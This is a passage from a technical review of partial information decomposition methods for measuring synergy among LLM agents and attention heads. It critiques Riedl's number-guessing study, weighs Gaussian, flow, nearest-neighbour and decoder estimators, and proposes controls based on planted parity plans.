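Both results can be true because Fisher's method uses the size of every p-value, not just whether it is below 0.05. It sums the logarithms of the p-values, so weak evidence from many groups adds up. If all 200 groups in one condition had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would still be below 10⁻¹⁶. Riedl's groups must have had p-values a little lower than expected by chance, with few very low.

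The pooled result therefore shows that real logs tend to score slightly higher than shuffled ones, but it doesn't identify which groups have synergy. The test is almost useless for judging a single group, because it would flag fewer groups than a test that flagged 5% of them at random.

The corrected scores lead to the same conclusion. After Riedl removed linear trends, the median score was 0.073 bits, and the middle half of the groups scored between −0.04 and 0.17. The highest score was 4.9 bits, which can't be the amount of synergy in that group because a group error with two categories has at most 1 bit of entropy. The uncorrected score therefore can't be much above 1 bit, and most of the 4.9 bits must come from subtracting a very negative score for the shuffled logs.

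Shorter logs weakened the result further. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the pooled test was still significant overall, but only marginal in the persona condition (p = 0.059). With ten rounds, it was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.028).

The pair test is more useful for a single group, because 32% of all groups had a p-value below 0.05, about six times the 5% expected by chance. That advantage depends on whether the shuffled logs are a fair comparison. Shuffling rounds in blocks of two can make agents that merely repeat themselves look coordinated, as the previous section showed.

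### The remark about MMI

For the pair test, Riedl used I_min as the main definition of redundancy and MMI as a check. However, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, gives MMI as the definition used for these results. Riedl calls MMI the more conservative choice because it typically overestimates redundancy.

This has the direction wrong, because overestimating redundancy raises synergy instead of lowering it.

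With MMI, the share of significant groups fell from 32% to 20%. But Riedl changed the correction for sampling bias at the same time and also applied MMI to the shuffled logs, so the drop doesn't show that MMI itself is conservative. BROJA would have been a stricter check. Without it, the pair test can't determine how much of the measured synergy comes from habit.

### Synergy from feedback alone

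The binary-search agents in Riedl's coordination-free baseline have no randomness, so all agents in a group make the same guess. As a result, the group nearly always oscillates, and it wins only when the target is divisible by the group size. Riedl removed this pattern from the real guesses and still found positive scores on the group test, with a median of 0.110 bits.

That rules out the explanation that a textbook binary search produces the synergy by itself, but the synergy could still come from agents responding to feedback independently and a little randomly, as language models at a temperature of 1 are likely to do.

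A small example shows that such agents can have synergy. Nine agents each guess "high" or "low", and the feedback is "too high" if at least five guess high and "too low" otherwise. In the next round, each agent follows the feedback 60% of the time and does the opposite 40% of the time. The agents have no memory and never consider one another.

Because nine weak responses add up, the group's error changes direction 73% of the time. The current direction therefore gives 0.163 bits of information about the next one. A single agent's guess gives only about 0.016 bits, because it is an unreliable clue to the total. The group score is

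Ψ = 0.163 − 9 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.02 bits

This score is calculated from exact probabilities, so it isn't due to sampling error, and it is positive under any PID with non-negative atoms. The synergy is real, but the game creates it by adding up the guesses and announcing the result. As with other shared influences, a time shift wouldn't remove the problem.

The test result also depends on what the tester records. Before the next round, every agent in the example learns whether the total was too high or too low. Each agent's context then contains the full 0.163 bits, so the information is redundant among the agents when they act and looks synergistic only in a record of their guesses. Much the same is true of Riedl's game, where every agent receives feedback that depends on the group's error.

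A better baseline would use the real agents' measured responses. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach to information cascades, in which a choice spreads from agent to agent. It measures how individual agents respond to others, predicts the network's behavior from those responses, and compares the prediction with full simulations. For Riedl's game, a tester could record how each agent responds to many histories of guesses and feedback, then simulate groups from those responses.

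In this game, though, such a simulation should reproduce the real groups, including their synergy, because feedback is the only connection between the agents. Any coordination must come from how each agent responds to that feedback. The theory-of-mind prompt may well change those responses in a useful way.

### Why this does not show a plan

The targets in these tests were the group's next error and two agents' next guesses, neither of which is a plan. If a group wins with five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6, an observer who has all the guesses can see that arrangement, but the group may not have chosen it beforehand.

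The agents' written reasoning contains the closest thing to a plan in the study. One agent in the theory-of-mind condition wrote that if others guessed 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". The agent intended to complement the group, but that intention was held by a single agent and anyone could read it in that agent's transcript.

Riedl writes that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it also occurs in simple systems such as models of contagion. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) gives an example of order without a shared plan. In a simulation of traffic moving in opposite directions along three lanes, each agent saw only its neighbours and had no memory, but the mixed traffic still sorted itself into one-way lanes.

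### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The last three columns give pooled p-values across all conditions.

| Model | Success: plain, persona, theory of mind | Group test | I₃ | G₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 1.000 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
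| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.662 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | below 0.001 | 1.000 | below 0.001 |

The pooled pair test was significant for all four models, and Riedl concludes that the capacity for synergy is robust in the more capable models. The other results varied considerably. G₃ was near zero in two of the three GPT-4.1 conditions, but the pooled test detected it in three of the four models. The redundancy characteristic of the stable GPT-4.1 groups may therefore not be typical.

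Groups of agents running Llama 8B, the smallest model, mostly failed. They guessed too high, overcorrected, guessed too low and rarely escaped the cycle. Riedl attributes this to the model's weaker ability to reason about others. I₃ was still highly significant for these groups. A group that swings back and forth is easy to predict, so predictability alone is not a sign that agents are working together. Differences between agents are not a sign of it either, since 80% to 92% of the Llama 8B groups had them.

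On the group test, 3.3% of the Llama 8B groups had a p-value below 0.05, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1. The pooled p-value was 1.000, compared with below 10⁻¹⁶ for GPT-4.1. A pooled value so close to 1 is unusual and suggests that real logs consistently scored below or tied with the shuffled ones. Agents whose guesses rise and fall together would produce this result, because the group test double-counts shared information.

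Qwen3 had a different problem. When an agent was told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it often failed to conclude that the others had changed their guesses, and kept rereading the instructions without answering. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Some agents recognised that the group was oscillating but still couldn't settle on a guess.

To get usable games, Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering it more than once. Qwen3 then had by far the strongest results on the pair test, with rank-test p-values below 10⁻⁹ in every condition. Repetition alone can raise scores on that test, so the instruction may have produced some of the apparent synergy.

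### Related experiments from 2026

Other researchers have since used the same game or similar tasks, but they measured behaviour or performance rather than synergy, so their studies are not replications of Riedl's main result.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) provides the closest comparison, between four language models and data from human groups of 2 to 17 players. In games where the feedback gave the exact size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while language model groups corrected about 139%. At 139%, a total that is 10 too high becomes about 4 too low in the next round. This alternation makes a group's next error predictable from its current one, even if the group has no plan.

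In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess for an entire game, which left fewer people adjusting at once. No language model agent kept the same guess for a whole game. Maini and colleagues also advised small groups of agents to adopt consistent roles, but found no systematic improvement. This fits Riedl's finding that the theory-of-mind prompt changed the groups' dynamics without significantly changing their success. Training was more effective. When Maini and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for keeping its guess, versions that kept it some of the time often solved more games than versions that almost always or almost never did.

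In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a number-guessing game in which some agents could see others' past guesses. It was one of six games they ran with groups of ten identical Qwen agents. In every game, changes in an agent's behaviour partly followed the past actions of the agents it could see, beyond what the group's overall trend explained. Because Ilami and Heydari controlled who could see whom, a tester could use their design to check whether synergy rises when agents can influence one another directly.

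*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that comes closer to knowledge that a group holds only jointly. Two agents each received half of a calculation. In one case, one agent could work out that its half was 39 and the other that its half was 34, and the answer was the product, 1,326. Neither had the other's number. Unlike Riedl's agents, which knew they were helping a group, these agents had no indication that anyone else existed. They shared only a storage space, which each could take for its own.

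With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. With separate stores, they never did. Success also depended on whether the agents looked at the store again after writing to it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed an instruction to check the workspace before submitting, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50.

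Abrahamsson and colleagues did not calculate a PID, but their task would suit one much better than the guessing game does. The tester knows the answer, knows that neither agent can work it out alone at the start, and can see when each agent reads the missing half. An agent that holds 39 already knows the answer is a multiple of 39, so the task isn't a pure parity plan. But a sound measure of synergy about the answer, applied to the agents' contexts, should be positive before they read the store and zero once both have read it.

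## Estimating synergy from internal activations

An agent's activations reflect what it has worked out more closely than its context or messages do, but a large language model computes thousands of activations for every token it reads or writes. The tester therefore has far more numbers to analyze for each observation, while the number of observations stays the same.

### Many dimensions and few runs

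Suppose the tester records 4,096 activations from one layer of each of two agents, for a total of 8,192 numbers. A covariance matrix lists how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. It would have 8,192 × 8,193 / 2 distinct entries here, or about 33.6 million, but would still describe only relations between pairs.

If each run has one plan, longer transcripts don't add independent observations of it. For example, if each agent writes 500 tokens in each of 1,000 runs, the tester has 500,000 vectors per agent but only 1,000 independent observations of the plan. A method that treats the vectors as independent can score well by identifying which run a vector came from instead of the plan. In what follows, N is therefore the number of runs.

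### Two opposite failures

The quickest estimators assume that all the variables are jointly Gaussian, so that the covariance matrix contains everything there is to know about how they are related. When the target Y is a single number, the formula is

I(X; Y) = ½ log₂ [ 1 / (1 − R²) ]

where R² is the share of Y's variance that the best linear combination of the activations accounts for.

If the activations are pure noise, the best combination will still fit the sample to some extent, because with enough random columns, some will match the target by chance. For d activations and N runs, R² is about d/N on average. With 400 activations per agent and 1,000 runs, it is about 0.4 for each agent and 0.8 for the two together. The formula then gives 0.37 bits for each agent and 1.16 bits jointly, so the estimated synergy is between 0.42 and 0.79 bits, even though the true synergy is zero.

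| Activations per agent (1,000 runs of noise) | Each agent | Together | False synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0 to 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

BROJA gives the top of each range because it equals MMI when the target is a single Gaussian variable. As with short action logs, the joint estimate is the most prone to overfitting, so most of the error is in the synergy estimate.

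A parity plan produces the opposite failure. If each agent's bit is written as +1 or −1, and the target is +1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ, then the target is the product X₁X₂. Its covariance with X₁ is the average of X₁ × X₁X₂, which equals the average of X₂, or zero. Its covariance with X₂ is zero for the same reason, and the two bits also have zero covariance with each other. With unlimited runs, a Gaussian estimator would give 0 bits for a plan that the agents jointly know completely.

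The two failures can also occur together. With 400 activations per agent and 1,000 runs, the estimator would give about 0.79 bits of synergy for a parity plan and about the same for noise.

Some hidden plans show up in covariances. In an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, one source holds the target plus a large random number, and the other holds the random number. Each source alone gives little or no information about the target, but subtracting the second from the first recovers it. A Gaussian estimator can therefore find a plan that the agents mask by addition, but not one that they mask by exclusive-or. This matters for interpreting the exclusive-or test by Liardi and colleagues, which used a Gaussian analogue of exclusive-or instead of actual bits.

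A tester could add products of the two agents' activations to the list of variables, and the right product would reveal a parity plan. But with 16.8 million products to choose from, the tester again risks fitting noise.

### Gaussian BROJA

BROJA normally requires searching over whole probability distributions, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. In 2023, Venkatesh and colleagues made the search manageable by considering only Gaussian distributions. The search must preserve each agent's joint distribution with the plan, so it can change only the covariances between the two agents' activations.

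*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut finds the true minimum as long as each source is jointly Gaussian with the target. If it missed the minimum, the synergy estimate would be too low.

To test the method in high dimensions, Venkatesh and colleagues combined independent copies of a small system whose atoms they knew. Each atom should double whenever the system doubles in size, and the computed values did, up to 128 dimensions for the target and for each source. A faster algorithm by Zhao and colleagues had errors of around a billionth up to 1,024 dimensions. Both tests started from the exact covariance matrix, which a tester with 1,000 runs doesn't have, so they show only that the arithmetic is feasible at close to the scale of a real model's activations.

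Venkatesh and colleagues tested estimation from samples at a much smaller scale, with a target and sources of 10 dimensions each. Their bias correction uses a known formula for the error in a Gaussian's estimated entropy to calculate the error in the joint information. It then lowers the total of the redundant and unique parts by the same percentage as the joint information. Over 100 random draws for each setting, the corrected values came close to the true ones even in small samples.

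They call this correction heuristic, and it could go wrong with more dimensions. Suppose two agents have practically the same 1 bit of information about the plan, along with 400 dimensions of noise each. With 1,000 runs, the uncorrected estimates are 1.37 bits for each agent and 2.16 bits jointly. The correction properly reduces the joint figure to 1 bit, a cut of 54%. But it also cuts the sum of the redundant and unique parts by 54%, from 1.37 bits to 0.63, which leaves 0.37 bits of synergy that doesn't exist. It also makes the unique information negative, unless the tester adds a rule to prevent that.

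Even a perfect correction removes only the average error. In the pure-noise example, the joint estimate would still vary between samples of 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 bits. When Venkatesh and colleagues analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice, they first reduced the data from each brain region to ten dimensions to get reasonable estimates.

### Normalising flows

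Real activations are not Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by training normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute reversible transformations. One flow reshapes each source and another reshapes the target, until each source is approximately jointly Gaussian with the target. Reversible transformations don't change mutual information or the BROJA atoms, so they can then apply the Gaussian method to the transformed variables.

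For a test with known answers, they distorted Gaussian variables by taking cubes and cube roots. The target had two dimensions throughout.

| Dimensions of the two sources | True synergy | Estimate with flows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100 and 60 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 256 and 256 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 512 and 512 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

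The estimates recover only 40% to 78% of the true synergy, but this is still clearly better than ignoring the distortion. With 256 dimensions per source, the plain Gaussian method gave 0.10 from a million samples.

On real data the error can go the other way. Zhao and colleagues analysed 10,000 images with yes-or-no questions about them, taking the image and the question as sources and the answer as the target. Synergy was the largest atom, at 0.76, which makes sense because answering usually requires both sources. But the four atoms add up to 1.24, more than the 1 bit of entropy a yes-or-no answer can have. The method assumes a continuous target, so a tester whose target is a discrete plan should be especially wary of it.

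Flows don't solve the problem with parity plans either. Each agent's activations are independent of a parity plan, and using flows to transform them separately for each agent doesn't change that. Their covariances with the plan are therefore still zero, so the Gaussian step estimates zero information about it.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each run, the tester measures the distance to the k-th most similar run, comparing activations and plan together. The tester then counts how many runs fall within that distance on the activations alone, and how many on the plan alone. If the activations are informative, runs with similar activations also have similar plans, so these counts stay small. A standard formula converts the counts into mutual information.

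Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024) extended this to redundancy in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* by counting a run as similar if either source is close. They checked it on four toy systems in which each source was a single number. The estimates approached the exact values as the sample grew, but more slowly with more dimensions or more information. Their main application used 100,000 data points from a simulated energy system.

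For a group of agents, the shared-exclusions definition of redundancy is a bigger problem than the estimation. In one of the toy systems, the first source gives 6.64 bits about the target and the second is unrelated noise. Since the noise adds nothing, synergy must be zero if no atom is negative. But the definition gives 5.53 bits of synergy, offset by a unique atom of −5.53 bits. Someone using it could wrongly conclude that an agent who knows a whole plan holds it jointly with a source of random noise.

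A tester can avoid this by using nearest neighbours only to estimate the three mutual informations, then calculating the range of possible synergy from them. But in high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the other points. Among 1,000 random vectors with 4,096 independent Gaussian components, the one nearest to a given vector is only about 3% closer than average. Real activations vary in fewer independent ways, which makes the problem less severe, but the tester rarely knows how many.

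*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) had earlier estimated BROJA for non-Gaussian data by separating each variable's own distribution from the way the variables depend on one another. The paper tested the method only on single-number variables, and exact answers were available for comparison only for Gaussians. The method finds an upper bound on unique information, so it underestimates synergy when the search stops short of the minimum.

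### Decoders trained on one agent or both

Another approach is to train a decoder that assigns a probability to each possible plan from the activations. The tester trains one decoder on each agent and another on both together, then scores them on new runs. If L is a decoder's average surprise at the true plan, in bits, then

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

Apart from sampling error, a decoder can't score more than the true mutual information on runs it hasn't trained on, so it doesn't produce information out of noise as the Gaussian estimator does. But it can fall short, either because it is too simple or because it has too few examples. Let g be the shortfall, with a subscript for the agent or agents. Subtracting agent 1's score from the joint score then gives

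(I₁₂ − g₁₂) − (I₁ − g₁) = (I₁₂ − I₁) + g₁ − g₁₂

If agent 1 is better informed, the term in brackets on the right is the upper limit on synergy. A weak joint decoder lowers the estimate of that limit, and a weak single-agent decoder raises it. The shortfalls of both single-agent decoders add to the estimate of the lower limit.

This can happen even when all the decoders are of the same type. Suppose the parcel's gate depends on whether two bits match. Agent 1's activations contain both bits, while agent 2's contain only whether both bits are 1. The true synergy is zero because agent 1's activations alone determine the gate.

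A linear decoder, however, gets nothing from agent 1, because no weighted sum of two bits separates matching pairs from differing ones. It gets 0.31 bits from agent 2. With both agents' activations it gets the full bit, because adding the two bits and subtracting twice agent 2's value gives 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. The tester would find 0.69 bits of synergy, and the lower and upper limits of the range would both equal this value.

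The single-agent decoders therefore need at least as much effort as the joint one. A tester can try several kinds, train them for longer and keep the best score for each agent. The tester can also plot the scores against the number of training runs. If the single-agent scores are still rising at the end, the synergy estimate is probably too high.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar design to 26 models that take images and text. The sources were the model's internal representations of the image and the question, and the target was the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question. To get a prediction from one source, they replaced the other with random noise of similar size. They then trained a neural network to estimate BROJA on 1,500 to 3,246 examples per dataset and tested it on another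 500 to 1,083.

Xiu and colleagues made two choices that could weaken the single-source predictions. They used noise in place of an image, and a model that has never encountered this may answer badly for that reason alone. They also replaced low-confidence predictions with equal probabilities for all the options. This is a sensible guard against false confidence, but when it affects mainly the single-source predictions, it can move information into the synergy estimate.

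BATCH, the type of estimator they used, has also underestimated synergy. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, in which all the information was supposed to be synergy, BATCH estimated 0.15 out of 0.56 and flows estimated 0.30. The 0.56 is approximate because it was based on trained models' performance in predicting the target. Because BATCH can be wrong in either direction, its raw score can't serve as a safe limit on synergy.

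### How much N runs can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can produce a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution and grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

To see why, suppose two agents always hold the same random label, so that their mutual information is the label's entropy. If there are 10 million equally likely labels, a tester who observes 1,000 runs will find no repeats about 95% of the time. The tester would almost certainly find no repeats with a billion billion labels either. Because the two cases look the same, a trustworthy method can't certify more than about 23 bits in either, which is the entropy of 10 million labels. With a million runs, the limit is still only about 43 bits.

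This is not a problem when the target is a one-bit plan, but it matters more when the target is the agents' next activations. Two vectors of thousands of numbers could share hundreds of bits of information, and synergy would then be a small difference between totals that nobody can certify.

Proving that an agent does not know something is harder still. If no two activation vectors are exactly alike, the data always fit some rule, perhaps one as complicated as a cipher, that determines the plan completely from one agent's activations. More runs cannot rule out every such rule. Finding synergy requires showing that single agents lack the information, so any finding based on activations alone assumes something about which rules an agent could plausibly use.

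In a laboratory, the tester can avoid that assumption by planting the plan and calculating how much information about it each agent's context contains. The tester can then make the same cautious comparison as with messages, subtracting the information in the best-informed agent's context from the joint decoder's score on new runs. Subtracting the information in each agent's context, rather than only the best-informed agent's, gives a conservative lower bound on synergy.

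### Reducing activations to a few numbers

Many of the errors grow with the number of dimensions, so most studies reduce that number first. In the noise example, going from 400 activations per agent to 10 cuts the maximum false synergy from 0.79 bits to 0.007. But the reduction can also create synergy if it removes part of what one agent knows, just as recording messages instead of contexts can.

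Principal component analysis is the usual way to reduce the number of dimensions, and Venkatesh and colleagues used it to get to ten. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In a language model, those directions may have more to do with the topic or wording than with the plan. A bit that shifts the activations slightly in one direction would disappear if dozens of other directions varied more.

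Choosing directions separately for each agent, by how well they predict the plan, can discard information the agents hold only jointly. In a parity plan, no direction in either agent's activations predicts the plan, so this method has no basis for keeping the bits that matter. The tester should instead train the two reductions together, passing each agent's activations through a narrow layer of perhaps five numbers and training a joint decoder to predict the plan from all ten. This can keep both halves of a parity plan. The narrow layers may still drop things that one agent knows by itself, so they can be used to measure what the group knows but not to show what a member lacks.

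Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used a more drastic reduction. They converted each step of a model's written reasoning into a vector, sorted the vectors into discrete groups, and measured BROJA information about the final answer. They wanted to find steps whose information was mostly redundant with earlier ones. Their score was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives they tried at identifying steps that annotators had marked as redundant. This is good evidence that a coarse reduction can preserve redundancy, but it doesn't test whether one can preserve synergy, which is easier to lose because it depends on how the details of two vectors combine.

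### Synergy between attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) looked for synergy between the parts of individual language models. In most models, the parts were attention heads, which gather information from earlier in the text. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, the sub-networks that divide up the model's work.

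They gave the models about 60 short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to dialogues that show empathy, and had them generate 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

For each pair of heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how much information the pair's two current numbers give about its next two. They decomposed this information with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends PID to several targets. ΦID has 16 atoms, because each of PID's four kinds of information can turn into any of the four at the next step. They used two of these atoms, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. For each head, they averaged each atom over all the head's pairs. They then ranked the heads on each average and subtracted one rank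 from the other.

Heads in the middle layers came out as the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

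Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. In all four models they compared, switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads also lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered scores the least.

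One training experiment updated only half the heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half beat updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the most redundant half by about 5.0. These figures describe how consistent the advantage was across runs, not how many more problems the models solved. With supervised training, there was no significant difference.

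These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not necessarily because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, which might matter more for some other reason, while the random heads come from the whole model. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help to settle whether synergy is the reason.

The measure also may not isolate joint information. The paper gives I_min as its definition of redundancy, and both I_min and MMI assign a full bit of synergy to two unconnected agents that repeat themselves. ΦID with MMI assigns even more. It puts 2 bits in the atom for synergy that remains synergy, which equals all the information the pair has about its future, while positive and negative values in the other atoms cancel out. Heads whose outputs change slowly and independently could therefore rank as highly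 synergistic. Shifting one head's series in time would show how much synergy remains without any connection between the heads.

Reducing a head's output to its length discards its direction, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a head produces the vector (1, 0) when the parcel is going to the north gate and (0, 1) when it is going to the south gate. The gate can be read from the vector but not from its length, which is 1 in both cases. The study also has no target outside the model. It measures how well the strength of the heads' outputs predicts itself, so even a perfect result wouldn't show what the heads jointly know.

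### Applying the method across agents

To compare heads in different agents, a tester first has to decide which activations to pair. Within one model, all the heads process the same token at the same step. Two agents write at different speeds, and one often waits while the other works, so the 50th token from one has no obvious match in the other. For a planted plan, the simplest solution is to take one vector per agent per run, just before the agent acts. This loses the time series but makes the runs independent observations. For a longer task, the tester could take one vector per turn and use turns as the time steps.

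The agents can run on different models, because PID doesn't require the sources to have the same number of dimensions or to represent things in the same way. But the tester can't pool runs that use different models for the same agent's role, because the same activation would mean different things in different runs. Updating a model partway through data collection causes the same problem.

When agents run on the same model, reading the same message will move their activations together, so the problem of shared influences returns. A tester who uses the next activations as the target, as in the study of attention heads, would need a comparison group of agents that read the same messages but can't influence one another. Using a planted plan as the target avoids most of this problem if the plan varies independently of the shared messages.

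The number of comparisons also grows quickly. If each agent has 1,000 heads, a pair of agents has a million cross-agent pairs of heads, and about 50,000 of these would look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. Averaging over all the pairs, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did, reduces the number of tests but would hide a plan that only a few heads hold. The tester could instead choose the heads using one set of runs and test them on another.

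Finally, the tester needs every agent's activations at the same points in the task. With open-weight models, the main difficulty is storing them. With closed models, usually only the developer can record them, so if a group includes closed models from two developers, neither can run the joint analysis unless they share data.

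## Checking the result with pooled readers, interventions and probes

The best way to check a synergy estimate is to run the same procedure on tasks where researchers have planted joint knowledge and so know what the test should find. Methods that don't use PID can then check the result on groups where nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Planting a known amount of joint knowledge

The sensor task by Chu and Shen suits this check well because its settings fix how much two agents know separately and together. A machine is faulty half the time. Each agent sees a sensor reading, which may be wrong, and holds one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the two bits match is another clue to the machine's state, but neither bit is informative alone.

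If the agents report only how likely they think a fault is, nobody can recover the clue in the code, as in the connector example. Chu and Shen tested their formula for this loss by combining the agents' probability reports with a rule that is exact for independent sensors, and separately giving the same model all the raw evidence. They scored both predictions by the average negative log of the probability assigned to the true answer, and took the difference as the measured loss.

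The nine settings differ in the quality of the sensors and the code. Each covers all 32 combinations of observations, weighted by their exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error. The table gives values in bits for five of the settings. The predicted and measured losses come from Chu and Shen and are for the larger of two Qwen models. The other figures follow from the task's probabilities.

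| Sensors and code | Each agent | Together | BROJA synergy | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% reliable, worthless code | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% reliable, noisy code | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 65% reliable, noisy code | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Worthless sensors, noisy code | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Worthless sensors, perfect code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

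The measured loss was close to the prediction in all nine settings. The three middle rows are especially useful for checking a synergy measure, because the agents together have 0.57 bits in each row, while the part that depends on combining the code bits rises from 0.11 to 0.57 bits. A measure that tracked only how much the group knows would give the same value for all three.

The first row shows that BROJA counts corroboration as synergy. The code contributes nothing there, but BROJA still gives 0.10 bits because two sensor readings are more informative than one. The reporting loss is zero in that row, and in the others it measures only the code's contribution. When a tester knows the exact probabilities, the loss can therefore distinguish a small parity plan from two agents who merely confirm each other's observations.

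### Groups that hold the answer and miss it

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) builds joint knowledge into more natural decisions. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks modelled on "hidden profile" experiments from social psychology. The facts all members share favour a wrong option, while the facts known to only one member reveal the right one. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

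In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate people. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and all four agents know that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel, so the only option left is North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

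Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Before discussion, agents with only their own facts were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Human groups also did worse than people with all the facts, but the gap was smaller. On three of the tasks, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when they had all the facts.

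Li and colleagues then made each agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't share them. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it.

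Newer models still have this problem. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents who took turns speaking solved 43% of the HiddenBench tasks, compared with 95% for agents who had all the facts. The groups had distributed knowledge of the answer but usually chose something else, so high synergy in a group's contexts is a poor predictor of what the group will do.

### Positive and negative controls

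Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks meant to require agents to pool their facts. They kept the 57 that agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. Most candidates failed at least one of these checks, which is a good reason to check any planted plan before relying on it.

But an agent with low accuracy can still have a lot of information. In an example from *PACE* (2026), which compares the benefits of extra agents, extra samples and extra thinking time, five agents weigh a decoy candidate against a better one. All five see four criteria that favour the decoy, and each sees two of the six criteria that favour the better candidate. The decoy leads by 6 points on the criteria each agent sees, but the better candidate wins by 38 points to 32 on all the evidence. A script confirmed this pattern in all 500 items.

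An agent that follows its own evidence will always choose wrongly, so an observer who has noticed the pattern can always be right by looking at any one agent's view and picking the candidate who is behind. A decoder trained on many items would learn to do the same. Estimates based on it would then give each agent the full bit, all of it redundant, with no synergy. The task still suits its original purpose of testing whether discussion helps. To serve as a positive control for synergy, it needs an equal number of added items in which the candidate who leads in each view is the better one.

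The controls below avoid this problem because they fix the information itself. They use two agents and the parcel delivery, with amounts in bits.

| Control | Each agent | Together | Synergy | Fault it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity plan | 0 | 1 | 1 | The test misses synergy |
| Parity plan plus two facts that both agents know | 2 | 3 | 1 | Redundancy hides synergy |
| Both agents receive both parity bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | The records leave out something an agent knows |
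| Split plan | 1 | 2 | 0 | The measure counts separate knowledge as synergy |
| Parity bits taken from an unrelated run | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too few runs, or a flawed bias correction |

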